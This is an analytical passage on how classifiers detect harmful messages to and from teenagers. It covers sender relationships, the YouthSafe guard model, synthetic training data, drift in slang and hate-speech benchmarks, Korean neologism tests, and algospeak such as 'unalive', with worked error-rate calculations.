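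GPT-4o's mistakes show that hostile vocabulary has little to do with whether a message is harmful. The model missed "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not", which contains no rude words. It falsely flagged a remark about "crawling around in the shadows for a long time" from someone who was only venting. Knowing more about the reader could also make a model too severe. In a separate test of how risky each message was, GLM-4 overrated the risk of 1,170 low-risk utterances without details about the reader and 1,275 with them.

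Li and colleagues cite 2011 research in which Marwick and Boyd found that teenagers often dismiss as "drama" what adults call bullying. A classifier trained on adult labels may therefore flag many quarrels that teenagers consider ordinary. The study can't show how often this happens because it includes only messages that adults had judged harmless.

### Why the sender matters

Li's participants were less likely to call a message toxic when it came from a friend, a partner or an acquaintance than when it came from a stranger. A reader can judge what a friend meant from how the friend normally talks, what happened between them recently and whether they are on good terms. With a stranger, the reader has little but the words to judge by.

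When participants did find a message from someone close to them toxic, they tended to rate it as riskier than a stranger's, especially if it came from family. Li and colleagues suggest that young people expect support from those close to them, so a cruel remark also damages a relationship they depend on. A teenager can ignore a stranger who writes "You're too sensitive", but may take the same words from a parent to mean that there is no point in complaining.

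Suppose 100 teenagers receive the same teasing sentence, 70 from friends who mean it kindly and 30 from strangers who don't. A classifier given only the sentence must treat all 100 messages alike, so it either wrongly flags the 70 kind ones or misses the 30 harmful ones. In this simplified example, knowing whether each sender was a friend or a stranger would remove every error.

Real relationships are much harder to use. A platform may have data on who follows whom, but this is a poor guide to who likes whom, and it seldom has data on who is whose parent. Classmates on a friends list can be bullies. Grooming is the worst case, because after weeks of regular chats the adult will look like a friend in the platform's records. Mehta and Giunchiglia list "you passed the vibe check" as a phrase that can build false trust and "keep it lowkey" as a way to ask for secrecy. A classifier that was more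 lenient with messages from friends would also be more lenient with the groomer's. It probably makes more sense to be lenient about teasing between friends but not about requests for secrecy.

### A guard model for young people's chats with AI

Teenagers also talk to chatbots, and either side's messages can be harmful. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model for these conversations. Fifteen young Americans, 11 of them aged 13 to 17, exported their chats with ChatGPT, Character.ai and other services and chose which ones to share. The team split the chats into 3,999 snippets, each containing one message and its reply. Three adult researchers labelled 918 of them unsafe.

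Many kinds of harm were rare or absent in these chats, so the researchers had language models generate more examples. GPT-4o wrote scenarios, each with a profile of the young person, a persona for the chatbot and a situation. DeepSeek R1 wrote the dialogue, because it refused less often in the team's tests. Three models voted on whether each snippet showed the intended risk, and the researchers checked a sample of 1,720. This produced another 8,450 snippets, about two thirds of the collection. The team trained an existing guard model, Aegis, on most of the data to create YouthSafe and kept the rest for testing.

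On the category of self-harm, grooming and mental health, YouthSafe reached an F1 score of 0.66 and Aegis 0.18. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches, or one minus the miss rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

YouthSafe's precision in this category was 0.74 and its recall 0.59. The comparison with Aegis overstates YouthSafe's advantage, because these scores measure whether a model names the right category out of eleven. YouthSafe had trained on those categories, while Aegis had only their descriptions in its prompt. A platform mostly needs to know whether a message is unsafe at all. On that simpler question, Aegis missed 25% of the unsafe snippets in the category and YouthSafe missed 12%, which is a real gain but a much smaller one than the F1 scores suggest. OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API and Llama Guard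 3 each missed more than 84%.

Yu and colleagues say less about false alarms, but their precision and recall figures imply that, across all categories, YouthSafe flagged about 21% of the safe snippets and Aegis about 23%. These false alarms had little effect on precision in the test, where 63% of the snippets were unsafe. In the real chats, only 23% were unsafe, so with the same error rates, 56% of YouthSafe's flags would be correct. Some of its false alarms came from role-play, including a chat in which the AI played the film killer Michael Myers.

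The labels are open to dispute. In one snippet that YouthSafe missed, a young person hopes to marry a girl, and the chatbot replies that with enough effort it could well happen. The researchers count this as undue influence because the reply might encourage unrealistic expectations, but plenty of teenagers would see it as simply kind. YouthSafe's scores measure how well it agrees with three adults, so they don't show whether young people would label the snippets the same way.

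### Whether invented teenagers sound like real ones

Nearly three quarters of the snippets in YouthSafe's test are invented conversations between a young person and a chatbot. Researchers have good reasons to invent data, since real chats between minors are private, getting consent takes time, and serious harm is uncommon in any small sample. But a classifier trained on a language model's imitation of teenagers may not recognise how teenagers actually talk.

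When Yu and colleagues trained the model without the synthetic snippets, recall fell from 0.89 to 0.67. Training without the real chats hardly changed recall but lowered precision from 0.88 to 0.80, which implies that the false-positive rate rose from about 21% to 38%. The synthetic snippets seem to have taught the model about rare harms, while the real chats taught it what harmless teenage talk looks like. These results probably exaggerate the benefit of synthetic data, because most of the unsafe test snippets were also synthetic and came from the same generator.

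*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written conversations with teenagers' own more directly. GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 wrote group chats about bullying, using the same scenarios that teenagers had acted out in ten chats. In one scenario, a shy boy invites his classmates to see him dance ballet. The models reproduced the broad pattern of the teenagers' chats, in which bullies gave more orders, made more accusations and swore more than their victims did.

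Each model got different details wrong. In the teenagers' chats, about 9 in every 100 words the bullies wrote were swear words. Grok's bullies used 38 per 100 and GPT-4o's hardly any, while Llama's matched the teenagers' rate. The bullies in the teenagers' chats joked in 13% of their messages, compared with 11% for GPT-4o, 6% for Llama and 3% for Grok. The victim's defenders joked in 5% of their messages in the teenagers' chats, but almost never in the models' chats. A classifier trained on the models' chats could learn that only bullies joke, and then flag a friend who is trying to lighten the mood.

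The evidence for this comparison is weak because it comes from only ten conversations, and the teenagers were acting. Kazemi's team also used a later English version of the chats, so the wording may not be entirely the teenagers' own. A GPT model classified which messages were funny. The swear-word counts should be more reliable because they came from a plain word list.

Three senior academics rated how plausible the chats were as exchanges between teenagers. They gave the role-play 4.38 out of 5 and Llama's chats 4.36. The similar scores may mean that Llama writes convincing teenage chats, or only that adults can't tell the difference.

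Teenagers are better placed to judge. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), American middle-school pupils played a game in which they chatted anonymously with one another and with GPT-4o-mini bots that imitated them. The pupils' votes correctly identified a bot 79% of the time on the first day and 87% on the second. However, in a game with three pupils and three bots, a pupil guessing at random among the other players would start with a 60% chance of being right. The pupils also learned to catch the bots by asking questions unrelated to slang, such as what colour the wall was.

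Some of the bots' slang was convincing enough to unsettle pupils. One "got really scared" when a bot began to say "no cap", which nobody in the group had taught it. Bot and human messages still differed measurably in length and use of informal words. The experiment doesn't show whether the bots' slang would fool teenagers who weren't looking for a bot.

Imperfect synthetic examples can still help train a classifier. Kazemi and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that classifiers trained on synthetic bullying performed nearly as well as those trained on authentic data. The safest approach is probably to use invented conversations to add rare harms to the training data, and to test the classifier only on messages that teenagers wrote. But invented conversations will lack some of the worst scenarios, because language models refuse to write them. For YouthSafe, the models would not produce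 usable examples of six kinds of harm, including a chatbot that starts an abusive sexual exchange with a young user.

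## How a fixed classifier loses accuracy as words change

Even a classifier trained on real teenage messages, with labels from teenagers, would go out of date, because teenagers keep changing how they write and the model does not change after training. Researchers call this change in language "drift". Drift is a real problem, but published measurements of it often include other effects, such as hateful posts becoming rarer.

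### What drift changes

Let x be a message and y its correct label, harmful or harmless. The probability of each combination at a given time is the product of two quantities:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often people write each message x. P(y | x) is the chance that a message with that wording has the label y, either harmful or harmless. This chance is often between 0 and 1 because the same words can be cruel from one sender and friendly from another. Drift is a change in either quantity after developers have collected their training data.

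A fixed classifier always gives the same message the same label, written ŷ(x). Its error rate at time t is therefore

error(t) = Σₓ Pₜ(x) × Pₜ(y ≠ ŷ(x) | x)

The classifier's expected error rate is the average chance that it mislabels a message, with each possible message weighted by how common it is. This rate can rise because people write more of the messages the classifier was already bad at, or because the correct labels have changed.

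A change in the mix of texts can also make harm rarer, which lowers precision even if the classifier's false positive and false negative rates stay the same. Anyone who measures drift has to separate this effect from a real loss in the classifier's ability to tell harmful text from harmless text.

### New words, new meanings and new norms

A newly coined word changes P(x), because people start to write messages that nobody wrote before. The word is missing from the classifier's training data. Most current models split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces from their vocabulary, so "doomscrolling" might become "doom" and "scrolling", and they also use the rest of the message. This often works, but the classifier will probably miss a new insult if it is the only hostile word in a message, and a harmless new word with a hostile-looking piece can cause a false alarm.

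When an old word takes on a new meaning, a classifier can be misled by what it learned about the old one. "Gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult in Britain. *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection* (McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Karen", which by 2020 was an insult for an entitled and often racist white woman. A classifier trained on tweets from 2019 would have seen it mostly as a name, so it could miss the insult. Negative words can also become positive, which causes false alarms. "Sick", for example, came to mean "excellent" in the early 1980s.

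A classifier also finds it harder to learn a new meaning for an old word than to learn a new word. Suppose that 1,000 training messages contain an old word, 20 of them harmful, and that the word is now used as an insult half the time. If developers add 100 current examples, 50 of them harmful, the training data will contain 70 harmful uses out of 1,100, or 6.4%. For a new word, the same 100 examples would give the correct figure of 50%. A real model also uses the surrounding words, so it would do better than this count, but the old examples still bias it towards the old meaning.

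A norm can change while a word's meaning stays the same. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) mentions terms for Asian communities that became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic, as well as reclaimed slurs. In these cases, P(y | x) changes for messages people were already writing. A model can process every word correctly and still give the wrong label, because the labels it was trained on are now wrong. An old test set won't expose the problem, since its labels are wrong in the same way.

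### Early tests of drift

The 2026 paper *HALTT* accompanies a lexicon of the same name, which lists hateful words with dated meanings. The paper says that hate speech classifiers consistently lose a lot of accuracy on texts written long before or after their training data. The early studies found more mixed results.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues of Italian tweets about immigrants. Florio's team found that adding training tweets from shortly before the test period helped a great deal, while just adding more tweets did not. The topics of offensive tweets also changed quickly.

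Jin's team then ran a broader test on five collections of posts in four languages, splitting each collection in two ways. In the random split, the training and test posts came from the same period. In the chronological split, the model trained on the oldest 70% of posts and was tested on the newest 15%. Both splits kept the same share of abusive posts, so changes in the rate of abuse could not distort the comparison. The table shows the macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts, for the best model on each collection.

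| Collection | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 92.1 | 91.4 |

On the first collection, the miss rate rose from 16% to 60%, though the paper's overall averages don't quite match that figure and imply about 53%. The model had become less likely to flag text, whether abusive or not, so its false-positive rate fell from 8% to 3%.

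Most of this loss had little to do with words changing their meaning. Many of the later abusive tweets attacked Kat, Andre and other contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show. The annotators knew the show and labelled the attacks sexist. The names were rare in the model's training data, and it missed a tweet about slapping Kat's face with a spatula but caught similar tweets that contained words such as "her" or "girls". When the researchers removed topic words from the data, the gap between the splits shrank from 12.9 points to 9.7.

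The show appeared often in the data partly because the original collectors had used it as a search term. The Chinese collection came from general searches about gender, and the model lost less than a point over eight years. Time alone is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier will lose. Among teenagers, a feud over a new streamer could reduce accuracy as much as a new slang word.

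Jin and colleagues also tried OpenAssistant, a language model not trained on these labels and built after the tweets were written. It did no worse on the later tweets, and on the first collection it did 7 points better, perhaps because those tweets contained more swearing.

### Yearly scores in *Hatevolution*

Di Bonaventura's team tested 20 newer models, including GPT-4o and Perspective API, on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The posts are the English version of a collection that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*, built around Singapore, so they are not a sample of teenage slang. The researchers asked the language models to label each post "respectful" or "toxic". They calculated the macro F1 for each year t and averaged it over the T = 6 years:

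time-sensitive F1 = (1/T) Σₜ F1ₜ

GPT-4o did best, with an average of 0.71, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Fifteen of the 20 models scored lower on hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017, while 19 scored higher on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely too much on old associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and fail to recognise newer ones.

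GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, after the last of the posts, so it could cover the slang of every year in the test. Outdated training data therefore can't fully explain the fall. GPT-4o might still interpret recent meanings less accurately than old ones, because its training data contains fewer examples of them, but most of the fall has a simpler explanation.

Hateful posts became rarer in the test data. The paper doesn't report their share by year, but it can be worked out from the results of FLAN-T5-small, one of the weakest models, which never labelled a post hateful. Its recall on harmless posts was therefore 1 and its precision was p, the share of posts that were harmless, which gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). Its F1 was 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, which means the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 29%.

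Once that share is known, a model's F1 scores on hateful and harmless posts determine its miss rate and false-positive rate. The table shows both estimated rates for four models in 2017 and 2022.

| Model | F1 on hateful posts | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.60 | 19% → 19% | 31% → 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68 → 0.53 | 13% → 7% | 66% → 67% |
| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 51% → 51% | 44% → 44% |
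| Perspective API | 0.49 → 0.44 | 65% → 66% | 8% → 8% |

None of the four models missed noticeably more hate in 2022. The error rates of mT0-large, which the paper uses to illustrate the decline, barely changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, so the 2022 posts were new to it, yet it missed fewer hateful posts than before. About four fifths of GPT-4o's fall in F1 comes from the change in the share of posts that were hateful. The rest comes from extra false alarms, which could be due to drift.

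The yearly scores are weak evidence of drift, because a classifier with constant error rates would have produced much the same decline. But these estimates don't show that hate speech classifiers are immune to drift. They cover only two years and four models, and they assume that FLAN-T5-small gave a usable answer for nearly every post.

### Sentences that differ by one new word

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* isolates the effect of vocabulary better. It uses 341 pairs of Reddit sentences, where the second sentence replaces one word in the first with a neologism from 2020 to 2023 without changing the meaning. Some of the neologisms are new terms, such as "long covid", some are built from existing words, such as "doomscrolling", and some are old words with new meanings, such as "ice" for a petrol or diesel vehicle. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences, with substantial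 agreement.

Since the meaning stays the same, the model's label should too. If ŷ(s₁ᵢ) and ŷ(s₂ᵢ) are its labels for the two sentences of pair i, and N is the number of pairs, then

label flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷ(s₁ᵢ) ≠ ŷ(s₂ᵢ)]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% of pairs and Perspective API in 2.9%. A low rate can be misleading, because a model that calls everything harmless never changes its label. OpenAI's moderation service had a rate of zero for this reason.

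A rate of 9% is too high for a change that shouldn't affect the label, but the newness of the words may explain little of it. The researchers didn't measure how often the models changed their label when an ordinary synonym replaced the word. If novelty were the cause, the rate should also be higher for newer words, but it wasn't. GPT-4o changed its label for 10.4% of the pairs with words from 2020, 7.8% for 2021 and 9.0% for 2022. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was about 12% for words from both 2020 and 2022, although its training data ended between those years. The rate also combines misses with false alarms, and few of the words resemble the insults that teenagers use.

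### Whether old benchmarks still rank models correctly

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared model rankings on four undated hate speech benchmarks, including HateCheck, with rankings on the yearly posts. They report correlations between −0.15 and −0.28 and conclude that the benchmarks are unreliable predictors of performance on the yearly posts. With only 20 models, however, the 90% confidence interval for every correlation includes zero. The interval for HateCheck runs from −0.59 to 0.13.

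The negative correlations also don't match the scores in the paper. Ranking the 20 models by their published F1 scores gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 with the yearly test, depending on the benchmark, and 0.57 to 0.68 with F1 on the sentence pairs. The negative figures therefore appear to be a mistake, and models that did well on the old benchmarks mostly did well on these two tests too.

The old benchmarks are less good at identifying the best model. Four versions of one classifier were trained on successive rounds of sentences that people wrote to fool earlier versions. The HateCheck score rose from 0.62 for the first version to 0.95 for the fourth, the highest of all 20 models, so a developer who chose by HateCheck alone would have picked the fourth version. But its average score on the yearly posts was 0.59, about the same as the first version's 0.60 and well below GPT-4o's 0.71.

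### What models know about words near their training cutoff

A language model's training cutoff is the date when its training text ends. A harm classifier built on such a model also depends on the date of its labelled examples, which may be much older. A recent cutoff can help the classifier interpret new slang, but it doesn't update the labels.

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested how a model's cutoff affects its knowledge of new words. They collected 4,271 Korean neologisms, estimated the year each first appeared, and asked 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026 to define them. A language model from a different company judged the definitions, and the table shows the percentage it rated fully correct.

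| Models | Word alone, before cutoff | Word alone, after cutoff | With a sentence, before cutoff | With a sentence, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models (average) | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| 8 open-weight models (average) | 11.1 | 1.1 | 31.4 | 15.3 |

The models could define some words dated after their cutoff because a word's parts may suggest its meaning, and because some words were in use before the earliest example the researchers found. The averages for these later words are less certain for the newest models, since only 237 of the words date from 2025 or 2026.

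A model's coverage of new words declines well before its training cutoff. The researchers followed five models year by year, and each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. A word that spreads in the spring may appear in very little of the training text collected by the autumn. A platform that buys a model with a cutoff six months ago should therefore assume that the model has learned little of the past year's slang.

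Colloquial words were the hardest to define. Given the word alone, the proprietary models defined about 27% of them, compared with 37% of institutional terms. Half of the colloquial words are blends or abbreviations, which leave out most of the parts that would explain them. One Korean word for a sudden awkward silence keeps one syllable from each of three words, much as "smh" keeps one letter from each word of "shaking my head".

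A classifier always sees the word in a message, so the results for words shown in a sentence are more relevant. They may still overstate performance on chat, because the example sentences come partly from news articles and books, which usually give more context than a four-word message. When the models couldn't define a word, they still chose it correctly to complete a sentence 85.9% of the time in a multiple-choice test. They may therefore know roughly what kind of word it is without knowing whether it is an insult. Kim and colleagues found that web search narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

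*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 1,785 words that first appeared in Korean news between 2020 and 2024. Nine models wrote definitions, which another model scored out of 10. The average score was 5.9 when the models saw only the word and 7.2 when they also saw an example sentence. Scores fell for more recent words, but less steeply when the models saw an example. GPT-5.4 scored 8.7 with examples, but this isn't directly comparable with the much lower results in *KoAGE*, because *KoNeoBench* gives credit for partly correct and well-written definitions, while Kim's team counted only fully correct ones.

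Most of the nine models came out after most of the words had appeared, so Lee and colleagues think the training cutoff can't fully explain the low scores and that the rarity of new words also contributes. If they are right, even a model with a recent cutoff could be unfamiliar with youth slang that stays in private chats, because little of it would reach the training data.

Both benchmarks leave out old words with new meanings, because it is hard to tell when a new meaning took hold. They therefore don't test changes like the one in "gammon", where a model may be confident and wrong. They also test definitions, but in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study, GPT-4 could often define an expression without recognising its harmful use.

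### How fast youth terms appear and fade

The Korean surveys behind *KoNeoBench* recorded roughly 400 new words a year from 2020 to 2024. The words come from newspapers and the editors excluded expressions specific to one group, so this figure isn't a rate for teenage slang. Many of the words concern politics, the economy or the pandemic.

Kim and colleagues searched more widely, including in messenger chats, video comments and community posts. Almost a third of their words were missing from the lexicographers' published lists. They also ran an English version of their program, which found 210 neologisms on Reddit and 160 in online news. These numbers aren't rates either, because the program checked only the 2,000 most promising candidates from each source.

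Dictionaries can record a word years after people start using it. For Korean words of obscure origin, searching for actual uses changed the date of first known use by an average of 4.5 years from the date in lexicographic sources. A classifier whose developers wait for a dictionary entry would miss much of the period when a word is in use.

Existing words seem to gain or lose offensive meanings less often. McGillivray and colleagues compared tweets from 2019 and 2020 and found that only a small number of words had done so. These words may still cause many errors if they are popular, as "Karen" was.

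None of these studies measures how long words stay in use or separates teenagers from adults. How long slang lasts determines whether updating a classifier is worth the effort. If an insult is popular for 12 months and developers need nine to notice it, label examples and retrain, the new version will help for only three months. If the insult stays popular for five years, the new version will help for more than four.

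To measure drift in teenagers' language directly, researchers would need dated messages from teenagers, labeled at the time by other teenagers. They could then run one unchanged classifier on each month's messages and track its miss rate and false-positive rate separately, so that a change in how common harm is would not look like a loss of accuracy. They would also have to label some messages the classifier had not flagged, because any harm it missed would be among them.

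## Algospeak: words altered because of moderation

Most slang would change even without moderation, but algospeak is a reaction to it. A classifier that influences which posts a platform penalises can therefore change the language it later has to classify.

### How an altered word spreads

An algospeak term often starts when a platform removes a video, or hardly anyone watches it, and the creator suspects that one word was to blame. In the next video, the creator respells the word or replaces it. Viewers copy the new version, some to be safe and some because it's funny. If it becomes common enough, the platform may start to treat it like the original word, and some users then move on to another.

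Some replacements outlive this cycle and become ordinary slang. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) traces the popularity of "unalive" to a 2013 Spider-Man cartoon in which Deadpool uses it to avoid saying "the k-word". It later spread on TikTok as a substitute for "kill" and "suicide", and some people now think of it as Gen Z slang. According to Scientific American, it has replaced "kill" even in some offline settings. A teenager who picks up the word from friends may use it without ever thinking about moderation.

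The linguistic anthropologist Kendra Calhoun explains in an interview (Yates, *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, 2024) that "le dollar bean" came from TikTok's text-to-speech feature misreading "le$bean", a disguised spelling of "lesbian". A lesbian couple's video made the mistake popular, and lesbian users adopted it to describe themselves. A filter that blocked the phrase today would probably catch lesbian users more often than people attacking them.

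People also alter words when they have little reason to. Hughes and colleagues cite altered words on Tumblr, which they say does not monitor text, and users who put asterisks in apparently harmless words just in case. Users have no public list of forbidden words to check, so cautious users avoid related words too.

### Who alters words, and why

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators in June and July 2022 for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*. They found the creators by searching for 70 well-known altered terms. The creators were aged 19 to 32 and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. They made videos about subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ life, race and books, which they felt TikTok secretly disliked even though its rules allowed them.

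Most of the creators had received at least one formal violation, such as for bullying, nudity or dangerous acts, and considered all of them undeserved. One creator who reviewed books used an emoji to discuss murders in novels. A queer creator who used a slur in its reclaimed sense said that TikTok always removed the posts as hate speech. Four classifiers made the same kind of mistake in the *HateCheck* tests.

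Many of the creators noticed that replacements stopped working after a while. One sex educator expected TikTok's system to eventually recognize "seggs" as "sex". These are impressions, since the creators couldn't see how TikTok handled their videos. Several resented having to write this way, because it took time away from making good videos.

The interviews show that people have harmless reasons to alter words, but they don't show how common those reasons are. The researchers excluded videos that showed graphic violence, nudity or extremism, and somebody who posts abuse is unlikely to agree to an interview. Only 19 of the 198 creators they contacted took part. All were at least 19 and had an audience to lose. A 14-year-old in a group chat has much less to lose, and may write "unalive" just because everyone else does.

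In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) found that TikTok users changed spelling, sound, word structure and meaning, and used gestures, most often for words about race, gender and sexuality. Familiar examples include "seggs", the corn emoji for "porn" and "accountant" for "sex worker". Calhoun told Yates that many of the study's examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators. The practice has also spread to posts that run little risk of removal, where people alter words to be creative, comment on society or show their political allegiance. Altered words in those posts are evidence of the writer's humour or politics, not of harm.

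In *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026), the linguist erynn young uses TikTok examples in writing, speech and video to argue that algospeak may be developing into a register, a style of language tied to a particular situation, as legal English is. If this is right, users share a set of habits more than a fixed vocabulary, so any list of altered words will be incomplete. A classifier that reads only text will also miss what speakers convey through sound or gesture.

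*@lgosp3@k* (young, 2024), an earlier essay on related research, reports finding no hateful uses but warns that the same habits could disguise hate speech and threats. Researchers have documented the harmless uses well, but nobody has measured what share of all uses is harmful, which a platform would need to know to decide whether to block a word.

### Altered words in Chinese video captions

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured how often creators alter words in 200,913 videos from 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels that retell film plots. At least 73 of the channels also operate on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, where they usually have a much larger audience. The creators mostly alter the captions but not the narration, which makes the changes easier to identify.

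Zhao counted only alterations that replace Chinese characters with Latin letters. Zhao used GPT-4o to identify candidate altered terms in captions and their meanings, then checked them by hand to produce a dictionary of 2,067 terms. A few stayed ambiguous, including one that could mean either "kill a person" or "dead person". Zhao did not estimate how many altered terms this process missed, so the study's figures are minimums.

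About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. For each topic, Zhao calculated an alteration rate:

alteration rate = altered uses / (altered uses + ordinary uses)

The table shows eight of the 15 topics.

| Topic | Altered uses | Ordinary uses | Alteration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.2% |
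| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.6% |
| Superlatives and words such as "first" | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 87,713 | 1.2% |
| Money | 2,677 | 240,813 | 1.1% |

Across all 15 topics, the alteration rate is about 2.7%. The count includes only words that at least one creator had altered, so even these words appeared in their ordinary form about 97% of the time. Many creators alter words, but most of them do so rarely. About 9% of the videos had an alteration rate above 10%. A classifier that recognised only the ordinary words would therefore do badly on a small group of videos but lose little accuracy on the rest.

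Superlatives such as "first" are the strangest entry because they are not offensive. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and the authorities have penalised many online merchants for making them. Platforms then added the ban to their own rules. Zhao argues that creators have extended it to film summaries that advertise nothing.

In 498 videos where the creator had inserted a paid advertisement, the rate of altered words was 1.3 percentage points lower than in other videos, after accounting for the channel, its audience and the length of the captions. Zhao had expected a higher rate, because creators had more to lose in these videos. Creators altered superlatives more often in videos with advertisements (3.0%) than in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day (2.2%), but they altered words about killing less often (3.6%, compared with 6.5%).

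Creators may have been most careful about words that the advertising rules mention, but that doesn't explain why they became less careful about violence, and Zhao doesn't explain it either. Perhaps sponsors wanted captions that were easy to read. The comparison is less reliable than the topic rates because it uses few videos and its figures for the whole collection contradict the paper's main results.

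Some subjects, including LGBTQ topics and the names of political leaders, hardly appear in the dictionary. Zhao suspects that creators avoid them instead of disguising them. A study of published posts can't measure how often this happens. It also provides little evidence about teenagers' chats, which contain fewer summaries of violent films and are less likely to earn money.

### What users believe and what platforms do

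YouTube, Meta and TikTok all deny penalising particular words, according to BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). A YouTube spokesperson said the company has no list of banned or restricted words and that context matters. Discord and Roblox, by contrast, openly offer word lists to the people who run communities.

Users have reasons to distrust the companies. According to the BBC article, documents leaked in 2019 showed TikTok telling moderators to suppress content from users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok described this as a blunt measure against bullying that it had since dropped. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta openly reduced the reach of political content. Both companies could suppress these people or topics without penalising any particular word.

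Algospeak can reinforce a false belief that platforms are censoring a topic. In 2025, people posting about the Los Angeles protests against immigration raids called them a "music festival" so that platforms would not hide their videos. The linguist Adam Aleksic told viewers there was no evidence of such suppression. The code word made viewers feel like insiders, so they engaged more with the videos that used it. The popularity of those videos then convinced people that platforms must have been censoring the ordinary words.

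Chance can produce the same illusion. Suppose a creator's videos usually get about 10,000 views, with large random variation, and the creator changes the wording only after one gets 1,000. The next video will probably do better whatever its wording, because such a bad result is unlikely to happen twice in a row, but the creator may still credit the change. A few of the creators Klug and colleagues interviewed similarly suspected that others were mistaking low view counts for secret penalties, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

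In China, creators' beliefs about moderation also differ from Douyin's stated policy. A Douyin vice president said that some of the supposed word bans were rumours and that the restrictions applied only to e-commerce, but creators kept altering words in ordinary videos. Zhao attributes this to a lack of trust.

Zhao also restored the ordinary words in a sample of captions and ran them through two commercial tools that creators use to find risky words before posting. Together, the tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, but flagged words that creators had left alone more than 4,000 times. Companies that sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, so their flags are poor evidence of what Douyin penalises.

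Platforms react to some altered words, at least in search. When Klug's team looked up its 70 terms on TikTok in June 2022, three returned no videos, only reminders of the rules or helpline numbers. Two referred to suicide and the other to cannabis. This is good evidence that TikTok had identified those terms, but it doesn't show that TikTok penalised every video containing them.

A direct test would require many pairs of videos, posted from similar accounts, that differed only in the suspected word. None of these studies ran such a test, and Calhoun points out that TikTok publishes no statistics that would answer the question. Who is right matters little for a classifier, because people alter their words whenever they believe a penalty exists.

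### One word from different speakers

An altered word shows at most that the writer expected a penalty. It doesn't show that the writer deserved one. "Unalive" could appear in any of these messages:

- "I keep thinking about unaliving myself and I don't know who to tell."
- "Police say the driver unalived two people on Saturday."
- "Nobody would even notice if you unalived yourself."

The first is a plea for help, the second a news report and the third a taunt. The second is plausible because newsrooms also adapt their wording. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, from the trade site Journalism.co.uk, describes how they try to avoid takedowns while keeping important stories available. Teenagers also exaggerate, as in "if we get more maths homework I'm going to unalive myself". Hughes and colleagues note that people use such phrases both as jokes and in real despair.

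A classifier not trained on "unalive", a substitute for "kill" or "die by suicide", may miss both a suicidal person's plea for help and a taunt telling someone to kill themselves. Adding the word to a block list catches both messages, but it also catches news reports and jokes. The block list also treats the plea and the taunt alike, although the first writer needs an answer and the second needs to be stopped. Training the classifier on altered spellings can help it recognise the word, but it must still identify who is threatening, mocking or confiding in whom.

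How many harmless messages a block flags depends on how often people use the word harmfully. The earlier classifier flagged 5,750 of 100,000 messages and was right about 800 of them. Suppose that 1,000 of the messages it did not flag contain "unalive" and that 30 of these are harmful. Blocking the word lowers the miss rate from 20% to 17% but raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 6%. The platform now has 6,750 flags, of which 830 are right, so precision falls from 14% to 12%.

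The general rule is simple. If a classifier makes F flags with precision P, and a new word adds n flags of which a share q are right, then

new precision = (F × P + n × q) / (F + n)

This is a weighted average of P and q, so blocking the word improves precision only if q is larger than P. In the example, q is 3% and P is 14%. A platform might still accept the extra false alarms to catch 30 more threats, but it should first estimate q by checking a sample of messages that contain the word.

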